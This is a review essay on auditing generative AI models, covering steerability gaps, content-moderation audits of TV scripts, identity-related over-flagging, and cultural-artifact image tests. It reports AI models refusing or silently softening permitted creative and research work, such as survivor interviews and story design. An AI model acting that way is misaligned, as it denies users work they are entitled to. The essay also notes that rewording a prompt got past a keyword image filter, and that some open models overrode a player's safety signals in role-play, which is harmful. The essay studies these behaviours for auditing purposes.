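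A failed match can also come from the software between the user and the model, rather than from the user's skill or the model's ability. MIT Sloan, a business school, describes an experiment in which participants tried to match a target picture using DALL-E 3. For one group, a language model automatically rewrote the prompts before DALL-E 3 received them. This group did worse because the rewrites often added details or changed the participant's meaning.

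The hardest objection to answer is that the targets may not resemble what people want. The steerability gap is an average over goals, and in this study the goals came from randomly chosen captions. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* distinguishes tasks with a clear goal from creative tasks, such as making a beautiful picture, where the goal is open-ended and users explore. Someone with an open-ended goal would accept many different pictures, so their gap may be much smaller than the one the study measured.

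In other ways, the study's task is easier than ordinary use. Participants could look at the target while they wrote, whereas most users have only an idea in mind. Real users also ask for things the model can't make, whereas the model had already produced every target in the study. The results are therefore good evidence that people struggle to get these models to produce a specific picture, but they don't show how often ordinary users are disappointed. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and newer generators follow written prompts more closely.

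### Rewriting headlines

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test on five language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Gemini. They had each model rewrite news headlines in a particular style and used the results as targets. Participants saw the original headline and the target, and had five attempts to write instructions that would make the model turn the original into the target.

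To prevent copying, the researchers banned any word that appeared in the target but not in the original headline. This made the task harder than normal use, where someone who wants a particular word can type it.

Each new instruction could undo parts of the output that already matched the target. In one case, the original headline was "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night", and the target was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant first asked for something like a sceptical scientific article, and the model's headline included "Artistic Evolution" and "Critical". Over the next four attempts, the participant also asked for a more creative opening, a less scientific tone, simpler words and the artist's full name. The last headline included the name Michael Gandolfini but no longer contained "Artistic Evolution"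 or "Critical".

In the study, 62 people wrote instructions for reproducing 118 target headlines, and 70 others provided 2,030 ratings. Raters were very satisfied with fewer than one in five of the generated headlines. They judged the last attempt closer to the target than the first about 47% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points, so participants showed no sign of improving. The ban on words probably contributed, because it often stopped participants from naming exactly what was missing.

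### Choosing pictures instead of writing prompts

If a model can make the target but people can't get it by writing prompts, a different way of giving instructions might help. Vafa and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model whose internals are public. The participant wrote one prompt and got a picture. Then, in each of four rounds, the program offered two variations, and the participant chose one or kept the current picture.

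The program made variations by changing the random noise from which the model builds a picture. If *z* is the noise behind the current picture and *ε* is fresh noise, the new noise is

$$z' = \frac{(1-s)\,z + s\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{s^2 + (1-s)^2}}$$

The number *s* sets the size of the change. At *s* = 0 the noise stays the same, and at *s* = 1 it is completely new. The denominator keeps the spread of the noise constant, since the model is designed for noise of a certain strength.

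Large changes help when the picture is far from the target, while small ones are better for finishing touches. The researchers used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to choose *s* for each round from ten levels. A simulated user always picked the variation closest to the target, and the reward was the improvement from the first picture to the last. After 60,000 simulated sessions, they tested the program with real people. Bentley (2025), in *The Steerability of Generative Models*, calls this approach reinforcement learning for human steering.

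The 500 participants worked on targets from PixelProse captions, as before, and on abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words. The table shows the average rise in DreamSim score from the first picture to the last, and how often the last picture was better.

| Method | PixelProse: average rise | PixelProse: last picture better | Tiles: average rise | Tiles: last picture better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
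| Writing prompts | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
| Choosing pictures, random changes | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Choosing pictures, learned changes | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

Choosing pictures with learned changes produced more than twice the improvement of writing prompts for both kinds of target. The exact factor is uncertain because the standard errors for writing prompts were large (0.010 for PixelProse and 0.015 for tiles).

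People choosing pictures also saw two new pictures per round instead of one, and they could keep a good picture when the new ones were worse. People writing prompts had to accept whatever their fifth prompt produced. Some of the advantage of choosing pictures may come from these differences rather than from replacing words with pictures. The differences hardly matter to a user, since keeping a good picture is a useful feature, but because of them an auditor can't tell from the result how much of the original problem was the difficulty of describing a picture.

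The method did not retrain Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the better matches were already in the model's producible set. The improvement is therefore direct evidence of a steerability gap.

### Estimating which outputs a user can reach

Vafa and colleagues measure how far people fall short of chosen targets. *GenCtrl* (2026), from researchers at Apple and Universitat Pompeu Fabra, instead examines which outputs a user could reach. It applies ideas from control theory, the mathematics of controlling systems such as aircraft, and treats a conversation as a system that the user steers by typing.

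What a user can reach may depend on the starting state, such as what the conversation already contains. If *R*(*s*) is the set of outputs that some input can produce from starting state *s*, the controllable set is what all the starting states have in common:

$$C = \bigcap_{s} R(s)$$

Suppose a user can get a formal or an informal reply at the start of a conversation, but only an informal one after ten joking messages. The model can produce both, but after those messages only the informal reply is in the controllable set.

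Nobody can try every input, so the toolkit estimates these sets from samples. If the sample is large enough, the estimate's error stays below a chosen limit with a chosen level of confidence. This is called a probably approximately correct guarantee, and it holds for any generative model and any distribution, assuming only that the outputs are bounded.

A simpler calculation shows how such a guarantee is possible without knowing how the model works. Suppose a type of output appears for at least 1% of sampled inputs. The chance of missing it in *n* independent samples is at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 samples. If there are 20 such types, the chance of missing at least one is at most 20 × 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 597 samples.

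As with any sample, the estimate can miss rare outputs, so the guarantee doesn't prove that everything outside the estimated set is impossible.

The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* gives the example of asking a model for an even or an odd number. Gemma3-4B, a small language model from Google, does this almost perfectly, while the similarly small SmolLM3-3B fails completely. The article also distinguishes controllability from calibration, which is how precisely a model follows requests. A model that always gave an odd number when asked for an even one, and vice versa, would be fully controllable, because the user could get either kind, but very badly calibrated. The user would have to work out that the answers were reversed.

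When a participant fails to reproduce a sampled target, an auditor can't tell from the failure whether no reasonable prompt works reliably on the model or whether a strange prompt would work perfectly. *GenCtrl* tested both language models and image generators and found that controllability depended heavily on the setting. An audit of one task with one style of prompt may therefore reveal little about how controllable the model is on another task.

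### Concepts that prompts miss

Researchers with access to a model's internals can bypass the prompt. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) compares prompting with steering in diffusion models, which build pictures from random noise. Steering here means adding a list of numbers to the values inside the model while it generates a picture.

Large commercial models are trained on so many images that nobody knows exactly what the data contains. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore designed their own training data, with three kinds of fault. Some concepts were rare, some were missing from the captions, and some nearly always appeared with another concept. The researchers could then make each fault worse and check whether the model could still produce the affected concept, from a prompt or through steering.

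As the data got worse, prompting quickly stopped working, but steering often still worked reliably. In the clearest case, the training captions never mention an object's colour, so the model can learn to draw the colour without learning the word for it. A prompt-based audit would record the colour as missing, even though the model can draw it.

For rare concepts, steering abruptly began to work once the training data contained a small number of examples. The researchers could add the numbers to the model's internal version of the prompt or to an inner layer of the network that makes the picture, and some concepts were reachable at only one of these stages. A failed attempt at one stage is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

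As with other searches inside a model, the numbers added in steering might contain the answer. Rodriguez and colleagues needed example pictures of the target concept to find those numbers, so information about the target did enter the process. But when the model had to put something in a position where it had never appeared in the training pictures, success with every method, including steering, sometimes fell close to zero. If the added numbers could force any picture out of the model, steering should have worked there too. These failures make it more likely that the successes drew on something the model had learned.

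Even so, users may be unable to reach a concept that researchers can reach through steering. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, under assumptions they consider practical, steering almost surely puts a language model into an internal state that no prompt can produce. They also illustrated the result on three widely used models.

An arbitrary steering shift will almost never put a model in exactly the same internal state as a prompt would. This is partly because prompts consist of separate tokens, so there are finitely many prompts of a given length, each leading to one internal state, while the possible states form a continuous range. The proof concerns only internal states, however, and two different states can lead to the same text. A prompt might therefore still produce the output that steering produced, but successful steering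 is not evidence that such a prompt exists.

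## Television scripts and the limits set by content moderation

Television episodes are better targets for testing what a model's filters block than pictures or headlines the model has already produced. A broadcaster has accepted each episode for an audience of a known age, so an AI company that blocks the same story is applying a stricter standard. The model's own outputs reveal little about what its filters block because they have usually passed them.

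In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) used television to audit OpenAI's ChatGPT. The idea came from the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. They had asked ChatGPT to write scripts from synopses of existing shows, and it often refused, citing OpenAI's content guidelines.

### From synopsis to script

The targets were all 1,392 first-season episodes of 100 shows popular in the US, including *Game of Thrones* and *The Simpsons*. Mahomed and colleagues collected up to three synopses of each episode: a sentence or two from IMDb, a medium-length summary from Wikipedia and, for 528 episodes, a detailed account from IMDb. This gave them 3,309 synopses to use as briefs.

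The researchers replaced names with labels such as "Character A" to make the models less likely to recall the real episodes. Some nicknames and misspelled names remained, and a plot can identify a show even without names. In one reply, GPT-4 wrote that the synopsis matched the opening of *Game of Thrones*.

GPT-3.5 wrote two scripts from each synopsis and GPT-4 wrote one. The researchers then sent the synopses, the generated scripts and 81 real scripts (nearly all from pilot episodes) to OpenAI's moderation service. This separate program scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of eleven categories, including violence, harassment and self-harm, and flags the text if any score passes the threshold for its category. The researchers inferred thresholds of about 0.62 for violence, 0.53 for sexual content and 0.42 for harassment from the results.

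The scorer checked only whether OpenAI's rules allowed the text of a generated script, and no other step measured how closely the script matched its episode. A script unrelated to its episode could therefore pass. Mahomed and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how faithful the scripts were.

### What the service flagged

| Scripts | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 81 | 69.1% |
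| Written by GPT-3.5 | 6,618 | 18.6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 3,309 | 17.2% |

Content moderation flagged at least one GPT-3.5 script for 96% of the shows and at least one GPT-4 script for 90%. GPT-3.5 had more chances to be flagged because it wrote twice as many scripts. GPT-4's flag rate per script was only about 8% lower than GPT-3.5's, whereas OpenAI had reported a 29% reduction in undesired content.

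Flags became more common as the age rating rose. The service flagged 50% of the real scripts rated TV-PG, a rating for episodes that may not suit younger children, and 71% of those rated TV-14. OpenAI's minimum age for users was 13.

Violence was by far the most common reason for a flag. Many of these flags were correct by OpenAI's definition, which covers any text that depicts death, violence or physical injury, as most crime dramas do. The broadcasters considered this content acceptable, but a more accurate program applying the same definition would still flag many of the same episodes.

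The researchers used a regression to estimate the effect of each genre while holding the other genres and the age rating constant. For GPT-3.5's scripts, drama raised the chance of a flag by about 26 percentage points, animation by 25, science fiction by 23, horror by 22 and crime by 17. Mystery lowered it by 8. The animation figure comes from only three shows, including *South Park*, and is due largely to harassment scores.

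### Why real scripts drew more flags

One explanation for the difference between 69% and 18% is that the models softened the stories as they wrote. Some evidence supports this. Real scripts scored high for sexual content, while generated ones scored low, even in romance. The detailed synopses also drew more flags than the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them, so the scripts often left out objectionable material that was in the synopses. Scripts written from the shorter synopses, however, drew more flags than the synopses themselves, because the models added violence or other flagged material.

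The generated scripts were also much shorter than the real ones. Mahomed and colleagues tried several prompts and kept the one that produced the longest scripts, but in that pilot test the scripts still averaged 576 words. The real scripts averaged 11,728, about 20 times as many. The researchers did not adjust the comparison for the difference in length.

A rough calculation shows how much length could matter. Suppose that the service flags a script whenever any 576-word stretch of it would draw a flag, and that the stretches are independent. If each stretch had GPT-3.5's flag rate of 18.6%, the chance of a flag somewhere in 20 stretches would be

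$$1 - (1 - 0.186)^{20} \approx 0.98$$

This is well above the 69% for real scripts. A rate of less than 6% per stretch would be enough to produce 69%, so on these assumptions real television would be milder, page for page, than what the models wrote. The assumptions are crude, because violence tends to cluster in a few scenes and a short script packs a whole plot into a few pages. Still, the headline figures alone are not enough to conclude that the models softened anything. A simple control would be to cut the real scripts into 576-word pieces and score each piece.

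The scoring also differed between real and generated scripts. The service's scores varied from run to run, so the researchers scored each generated script 20 times and each real one 60 times. When they compared pairs of generated scripts, they counted a script as flagged if any run flagged it. If they used the same rule for the headline figures, the real scripts had three times as many chances to be flagged. A script with a 2% chance of a flag in each run would have a 33% chance of at least one flag in 20 runs and a 70% chance in 60.

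### A flag is not a refusal

OpenAI's programming interface, which the researchers used for the audit, returned the scripts the models generated, including those the moderation service flagged. ChatGPT itself showed flagged text with an orange warning or hid it behind a red notice. The researchers couldn't tell from the moderation service's results which of these a user would see. Their data therefore show only that ChatGPT's filter would flag much of popular television, although Mahomed and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT would block it.

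Open refusals were much rarer. The researchers searched the replies for "copyright", "cannot fulfill" and "can't fulfill", and found 43 matching replies from GPT-4 and none from GPT-3.5. Thirty-four of the 43 still contained a script, which leaves nine refusals in 3,309 attempts, or about 0.3%. Some of those were unrelated to harmful content. For example, GPT-4 declined to write one *Supernatural* episode because the request was too long and complex.

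A search for three phrases will miss refusals that use other words. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason were identical. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons, so a search for stock phrases will find a smaller share of their refusals.

Silent softening is harder to detect than a flag or a refusal because the user gets a complete script and isn't told that it was softened. To find it, an auditor has to compare the script with the intended story. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), people checked the output of a language model used as a co-writer for several unwanted behaviors, including tone policing, which appeared more often in structured genres such as children's books.

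### Whose stories the filters flag

Mahomed and colleagues also looked for differences between scripts about different groups of people, but they had too few episodes to draw conclusions. Three of them took part in a larger study of this question. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, define speech suppression as the wrongful flagging of acceptable text. For an identity group *i*, their measure is

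$$\text{suppression}_i = \frac{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{acceptable, about group } i)}{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{acceptable})}$$

Suppose a filter flags 5% of all acceptable texts but 15% of the acceptable texts about one religion (these numbers are invented). The measure for that religion is 15 divided by 5, or 3. A value of 1 means acceptable texts about the group are flagged at the same rate as acceptable texts overall. For services that give scores instead of flags, the researchers divided the group's median score by the overall median.

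The researchers used age ratings to decide which texts were acceptable. They collected plot summaries of films and television episodes and counted a summary as acceptable if the rating was no higher than PG-13 or TV-14. Flags on these summaries are easier to call mistakes than flags in the earlier audit, whose targets included shows for mature audiences. Plot summaries are also usually milder than the scripts they describe. The researchers combined the summaries with a set of texts from OpenAI, and separately tested a much larger collection of online comments and posts.

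They tested five moderation services. The table shows the group with the highest suppression value for each.

| Service | Plot summaries and OpenAI texts | Online comments and posts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (flags) | Men, 5.05 | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 |
| Google (scores) | Non-Christian religions, 3.58 | Non-Christian religions, 1.20 |
| Anthropic (flags) | Men, 2.96 | White people, 1.97 |
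| Llama Guard (flags) | Non-Christian religions, 2.35 | White people, 2.33 |
| Jigsaw Perspective (scores) | Men, 1.22 | LGBT people, 1.58 |

These ratios need to be read alongside the underlying error rates. On the plot summaries and OpenAI texts, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged only about 3% of acceptable texts, which puts its rate for texts about men at about 15%. Anthropic's rate for texts about men was about 25%. When OpenAI's scores are used instead of its flags, women are the most affected group, with a value of 1.88.

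The high values for men may reflect the plots more than gender. When the researchers read samples of wrongly flagged plot summaries, violence was the most common theme for every service except Llama Guard, which often flagged summaries that seemed harmless. If the films tagged as about men contain more violence, a filter that reacts to violence will flag them more often. Proebsting and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the flags on film and television summaries to identity alone.

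One of their data sets avoids this problem by putting different identity words into the same short phrases, so plot can't explain differences between groups. OpenAI had trained its service on similar phrases, and the service's suppression value was at or near zero for most groups. It was still 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for terms about straight people. Across the full data, the reasons for wrongful flags also followed stereotypes. Services tended to flag texts about disability for self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions for hate.

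The study also supports the suspicion about length in the script audit. Every service except Llama Guard was more likely to wrongly flag longer texts or give them higher scores, after controlling for identity and data type.

### Blocked pictures

*Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) tested five image generators: Midjourney, DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's Bing, and three from Stability AI. The researchers wrote 161 prompts about people and subjects that can attract social stigma, such as illness, childbirth and nudity in art, and gave each prompt to each generator once. The generators blocked or restricted 24.17% of the 805 attempts. Because the researchers chose sensitive prompts, ordinary users would presumably be blocked less often.

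When a request was blocked, the system usually rejected the prompt, made a picture and then withheld it as unsafe, or showed a black screen. Black screens appeared only with DALL-E 3 on Bing, which also sometimes blurred pictures, asked for a more specific prompt, or returned fewer than the usual four pictures.

A reproduction audit loses information if it records both rejected prompts and withheld pictures as "refused". A rejected prompt gives no evidence about whether the generator could have made the picture. If a second filter withholds a finished picture, the generator did make something, and the filter classified it as forbidden content, which is weak evidence that the generator can make the target.

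Every generator rejected every prompt that contained "nude" or a related word, including a request for museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. When the prompt left the word out, some generators produced versions of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus*, whose central figure is naked. The first filter probably matched keywords, and rewording the prompt was enough to get past it.

Other decisions are hard to reconcile with the companies' published rules. Four of the five generators rejected a prompt for a breastfeeding baby, and four rejected a pole dancer, but none blocked an assassin or a mafia boss. Riccio and colleagues did not repeat their prompts, so some blocks on finished pictures may have depended on the particular picture generated.

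### Refusals by newer models

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 are now several generations old. Within weeks of the audit by Mahomed and colleagues, OpenAI replaced the version of its moderation service that they had tested. They could no longer run the old version, so nobody outside the company can repeat the audit exactly. Later models still refuse harmless creative requests, but the evidence is mostly individual cases.

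*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested current models on interactive story design tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four prompts (two for puzzles, one for a set of rules and one for a plot) after its safety filter classed them as harmful cyber content. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Some refusals disappeared when the researchers tried again, but for others they had to state that the content was fictional.

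Some models also declined because the prompt did not make clear that they should invent details. When asked to fill in a partly defined story, one replied that it had no specific game in mind and did not want to make up details. The researchers solved this by telling the models to act as narrative designers and invent content. An auditor counting refusals could easily have blamed a safety filter.

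Content filters can also stop the model that scores the results. Claude Sonnet 5, which rated the results in this benchmark, refused to rate two of them. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a content filter stopped Claude Opus 4.8 from classifying some examples. These gaps are mostly in sensitive material, so leaving the unrated attempts out of an average could make a model's results look cleaner than they are.

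Refusal rates can be much higher with real speech. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) tested language models on finding themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests, usually on the grounds that the descriptions were too graphic, so much of what the survivors said was left out of the analysis. Explicit language and African American English made refusal more likely, and one racial slur almost guaranteed it, even though the speakers weren't using it as an insult.

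### Playing the villain

Fictional villains can be used to test whether a model softens a character when it doesn't refuse. The target is a character from a published story, the brief describes the character and a scene, and the model has to speak and act as the character would.

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, did this with 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables* is at the top level, and Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king in *Game of Thrones*, is at the bottom. A language model looked for inconsistencies between each performance and the character's description, and gave each inconsistency a severity from 1 to 5. The final score was

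$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where *D* is the sum of the severities, *D*ₘ is the largest one, and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. A performance with two inconsistencies, of severity 3 and 2, over six turns would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1. The last term compensates longer performances for having more opportunities to go wrong.

The models' average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for good characters with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed good characters and egoists, so the models seem to start having difficulty when a character is selfish, even if the character isn't outright evil. Changing the prompt from "you are" the character to "you are playing" the character, or letting the models reason first, made almost no difference.

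Some failures were no gentler than the originals. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to charm her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had the two shout insults and threats at each other, while GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI that had the highest villain score, wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations. Claude had replaced deceit with open anger, and a moderation service that scores violence and harassment might well have rated GLM's version as less harmful. An auditor who used flag rates to measure softening would miss this change.

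Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. The pattern fits that explanation, but their study doesn't test it. They point to the low villain scores of Claude models, which are known for strong safety training, yet Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored lower still. The results for individual traits are also mixed. Deceitful and selfish villains received heavy penalties, but the average penalty was slightly higher for loyal paragons (3.43) than for manipulative villains (3.39). Villains may also be harder to write, or harder for a language model to judge. Scoring the original authors' dialogue the same way would help rule that out.

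Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They used 211 characters, about half from well-known works and half newly invented. A character's fame made little consistent difference, so memorisation can't explain much of the result. Morality made a large difference, and all five models did worse with immoral characters.

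They also compared results before and after further alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after it has learned to follow instructions.

| Measure | Moral characters, before → after | Immoral characters, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the character | 15.88 → 16.67 | 13.44 → 7.01 |
| Average of all three measures | 19.70 → 25.42 | 15.37 → 17.79 |

The gap in the average grew from 4.33 points to 7.63. The average for immoral characters still rose because the stories became better written, but faithfulness to those characters fell by almost half. This is the best evidence here that alignment training can make a model worse at reproducing a villain. Alignment training doesn't account for the whole gap, since part of it existed before that training.

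Jun and colleagues then adjusted the models' word choice to give more weight to the parts of a character's description that the models tended to suppress. This narrowed the gap considerably without retraining or loss of quality for moral characters. The models must therefore have been able to play villains better than they did under ordinary prompting, so the gap is at least partly an elicitation gap.

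### The case for strict filters

A moderation service receives only the text, and a threat in a crime script may use the same words as a threat that someone means to send to a neighbour. A broadcaster has editors, age ratings and time slots, but a 13-year-old may be using a chatbot alone at night. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that generative AI has contributed to harm, and that companies have good reasons to prefer flagging too much to flagging too little.

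None of these audits measures the harm that filters prevent. Speech suppression counts only mistakes on acceptable text, so a filter that never flagged anything would make no mistakes by this measure. The measure also can't identify a filter that is too strict with everyone, because a service that flagged every text would have a value of exactly 1 for every group. Deciding whether a filter is too strict requires a second test, on text that it ought to catch, and a judgement about how many scenes of crime in scripts it is acceptable to block to prevent one harm.

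Role-play shows why faithfulness can't be the only goal. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) had models play the antagonist in a game, with instructions to stay menacing and in character but also to respect safety signals from the player. A language model played users whose behaviour tested these rules. The two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B-it, tended to override the player's safety signals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to break character. A score based only on faithfulness to the villain would penalise Haiku for breaking character but would not penalise the open-weight models for overriding the safety signals.

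## Foods, clothes and buildings from many countries

An image generator may fail to draw a dish because it can't draw that sort of food, or because it never learned what the dish's name refers to. The second cause is common with foods, clothes and buildings that seldom appear in training data. Bohacek and colleagues' search through 32,000 concepts would miss most of these, so researchers testing for them have to write their own lists of targets.

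*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses 300 cultural artifacts from 64 countries, taken from Wikimedia, with 50 each for food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. Each artifact has a name, a country and a category. For example, banku is a dumpling from Ghana. The paper tests six image generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 [dev], Ideogram 2.0 and DALL-E 3.

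### Adding one fact at a time

Banku is a soft dough of fermented maize and cassava. The generator drew a bank when given only the name, and a man when given the name and the country. It drew food only when the brief also said that banku is a dumpling. A Ghanaian rater found the result a generic dumpling that did not reflect Ghanaian cooking.

The pictures of a bank and a man suggest that the generator had not connected the word "banku" with food. The third picture shows that it could draw roughly the right kind of thing once the brief gave the category. An audit with only the shortest brief would have recorded a failure without showing whether the generator didn't know the word or couldn't draw the food. The table adds a brief that describes the object's appearance.

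| Shortest brief that gives a good picture | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Name | The generator has learned what the name refers to |
| Name and country | The name is ambiguous, or the generator connects it only weakly with the object |
| Name, country and category | The generator can draw the object but did not know what kind of thing the name meant |
| Full physical description | The generator can follow a description of an object it may never have learned |
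| None of these | The generator can't draw the object, or the description or scorer is at fault |

Each brief also produces a new random picture, so an auditor needs several pictures per brief before reading much into a change.

A more detailed prompt can hide gaps in what the generator has learned. The word "dumpling" lets it make a passable picture without having learned anything about banku, and Rege and colleagues found that existing automatic scorers tend to overrate such pictures. One control would be to leave out the name and ask for "a dumpling from Ghana". If the pictures are just as good, including the name didn't improve them.

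Extra facts don't always help. They improved DALL-E 3's pictures of an amphora by the ancient Greek painter Hermonax, but not its pictures of a jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot. DALL-E 3 may be unable to draw a jebena, or the facts may have been too general to describe one.

### Scoring the effect of each fact

Rege and colleagues turned this idea into a set of automatic scorers. Let *I*(*n*) be a picture made from the name alone, *I*(*c*) one made from the category alone, and *I*(*n*, *c*) one made from both. A vision network measures the similarity, sim, between two pictures. The first scorer is sim(*I*(*n*), *I*(*c*)). For banku, it compares the generator's "banku" pictures with its "dumpling" pictures. Banku scored 0.49, while pierogi, the well-known Polish dumplings, scored 0.83.

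The second scorer measures how much the category changes the result:

$$\Delta = 0.5 + \text{sim}\big(I(n,c),\, I(c)\big) - \text{sim}\big(I(n),\, I(c)\big)$$

Suppose adding "dumpling" raises banku's similarity from 0.49 to 0.80 and pierogi's from 0.83 to 0.85 (0.80 and 0.85 are invented figures). Then Δ is 0.81 for banku and 0.52 for pierogi. A value near 0.5 should mean that the generator could already depict the category without the added word.

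A Δ near 0.5 could also mean that the generator ignored the extra word. If it kept drawing banks after "dumpling" was added, the failure would look like a success. The first scorer would detect that case, but neither scorer can detect a generic dumpling, because a picture that looks exactly like the generator's usual dumpling gets the best possible similarity.

A third scorer compares the picture with text. It averages how well *I*(*n*) matches the artifact's name and how well it matches the category and country.

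To check the scorers, Rege and colleagues hired three people per country who identified with its culture. These raters scored pictures from three of the six generators on a scale from 1 to 5 for qualities including similarity to four real photographs. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each scorer's scores and these similarity ratings. A correlation of 1 means the scorer and the raters put the pictures in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

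| Scorer | FLUX.1 [dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older: match to "culturally relevant to [country]" | 0.11 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Older: PickScore, trained on people's preferences | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Older: similarity to real photographs | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Match to the name only | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| New: match to name, category and country | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
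| New: Δ (sign reversed, so that higher is better) | 0.31 | 0.37 | −0.04 |

The new text scorer is far better than the older one, which checks only the country, but it barely improves on checking the name. Comparing pictures with real photographs still works best. But the new scorers need no photographs, which can be hard to find for rare objects. Δ fails completely on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Rege and colleagues attribute to that model's smaller training set and weaker associations between artifacts and places.

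Raters also judged how likely each picture was to be found in their country. Most of the scorers did worse at predicting these answers, and none had a correlation above 0.28. The wording of the question may be part of the reason, since a picture of a bank could easily come from Ghana but would be useless as a picture of banku, a Ghanaian dish.

The human ratings also show that general progress in image generation had helped little. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would be expected to beat version 1.5 in about 93% of public head-to-head votes, but its average rating for similarity to the real artifacts was 2.40 out of 5, against 2.09 for the older model.

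### Comparing ten countries

*Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025) introduced CultDiff, a test covering 50 buildings or landmarks, 50 items of clothing and 50 foods from each of ten countries. The image generators were Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. Each prompt gave the name, the country and a broad hint, as in "An image of plov from Azerbaijani cuisine, realistic". Thirty raters, three from each country, saw one generated picture at a time beside three real photographs and rated the similarity from 1 to 5.

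The researchers ranked the countries separately for each generator and type of artifact, which gives nine rankings. The table shows each country's average place, where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

| Country | Buildings | Clothes | Food | All nine rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| United States | 4.7 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| United Kingdom | 2.3 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| South Korea | 2.0 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
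| Pakistan | 9.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Azerbaijan | 4.7 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Indonesia | 8.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Spain | 8.3 | 8.0 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Ethiopia | 5.0 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| China | 8.3 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 8.9 |

Bayramli and colleagues conclude that the generators do better with countries that are well represented in data. The United States and the United Kingdom ranked high and Ethiopia ranked low, which fits that conclusion, but China's results don't. The study classes China as overrepresented, yet it came last in four of the nine rankings and never placed higher than seventh.

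That classification is uncertain. The study counts Asian countries as overrepresented because of their place in the Asia Power Index, which ranks countries by power, not by how many captioned pictures of their food are in a training set. China may have plenty of pictures online, but many of the captions will be in Chinese. A generator trained mostly on English captions would learn little from them, though the study doesn't test this.

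China's low rank could also be due to its raters. Only three people, all Chinese, judged the Chinese pictures, so if they were strict, China would rank low even if its pictures were as good as other countries'. The researchers also recruited raters in different ways, finding those from Azerbaijan, Pakistan, Ethiopia, South Korea and Indonesia through college communities and the rest through Prolific, the paid survey website.

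More pictures would not solve this problem. Suppose raters' strictness has a standard deviation of half a point on the 5-point scale (an invented figure). The average strictness of three raters then has a standard deviation of 0.5/√3, or about 0.29, and the difference between two countries' averages has a standard deviation of about 0.41. Two countries with equally good pictures could easily end up most of a point apart. Mixing a few real photographs with the generated pictures would have shown how strict each country's raters were.

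Comparisons within a country are more reliable because the same people made all the ratings. With all three generators, South Korea ranked near the top for buildings and clothes but near the bottom for food. Pakistan ranked near the bottom for buildings but near the top for clothes and food. A country's raters being strict overall can't explain these patterns, and neither can the country's overall representation in the training data.

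*CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) tested scenes from family life, religion and other social customs in ten countries. It used a larger pool of raters, with at least 25 per country, but only three people rated each picture. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, raters' agreement was 0.32 on whether a picture matched its prompt and 0.36 on its overall score. A few ratings of one picture are therefore weak evidence, even when the raters know the culture well.

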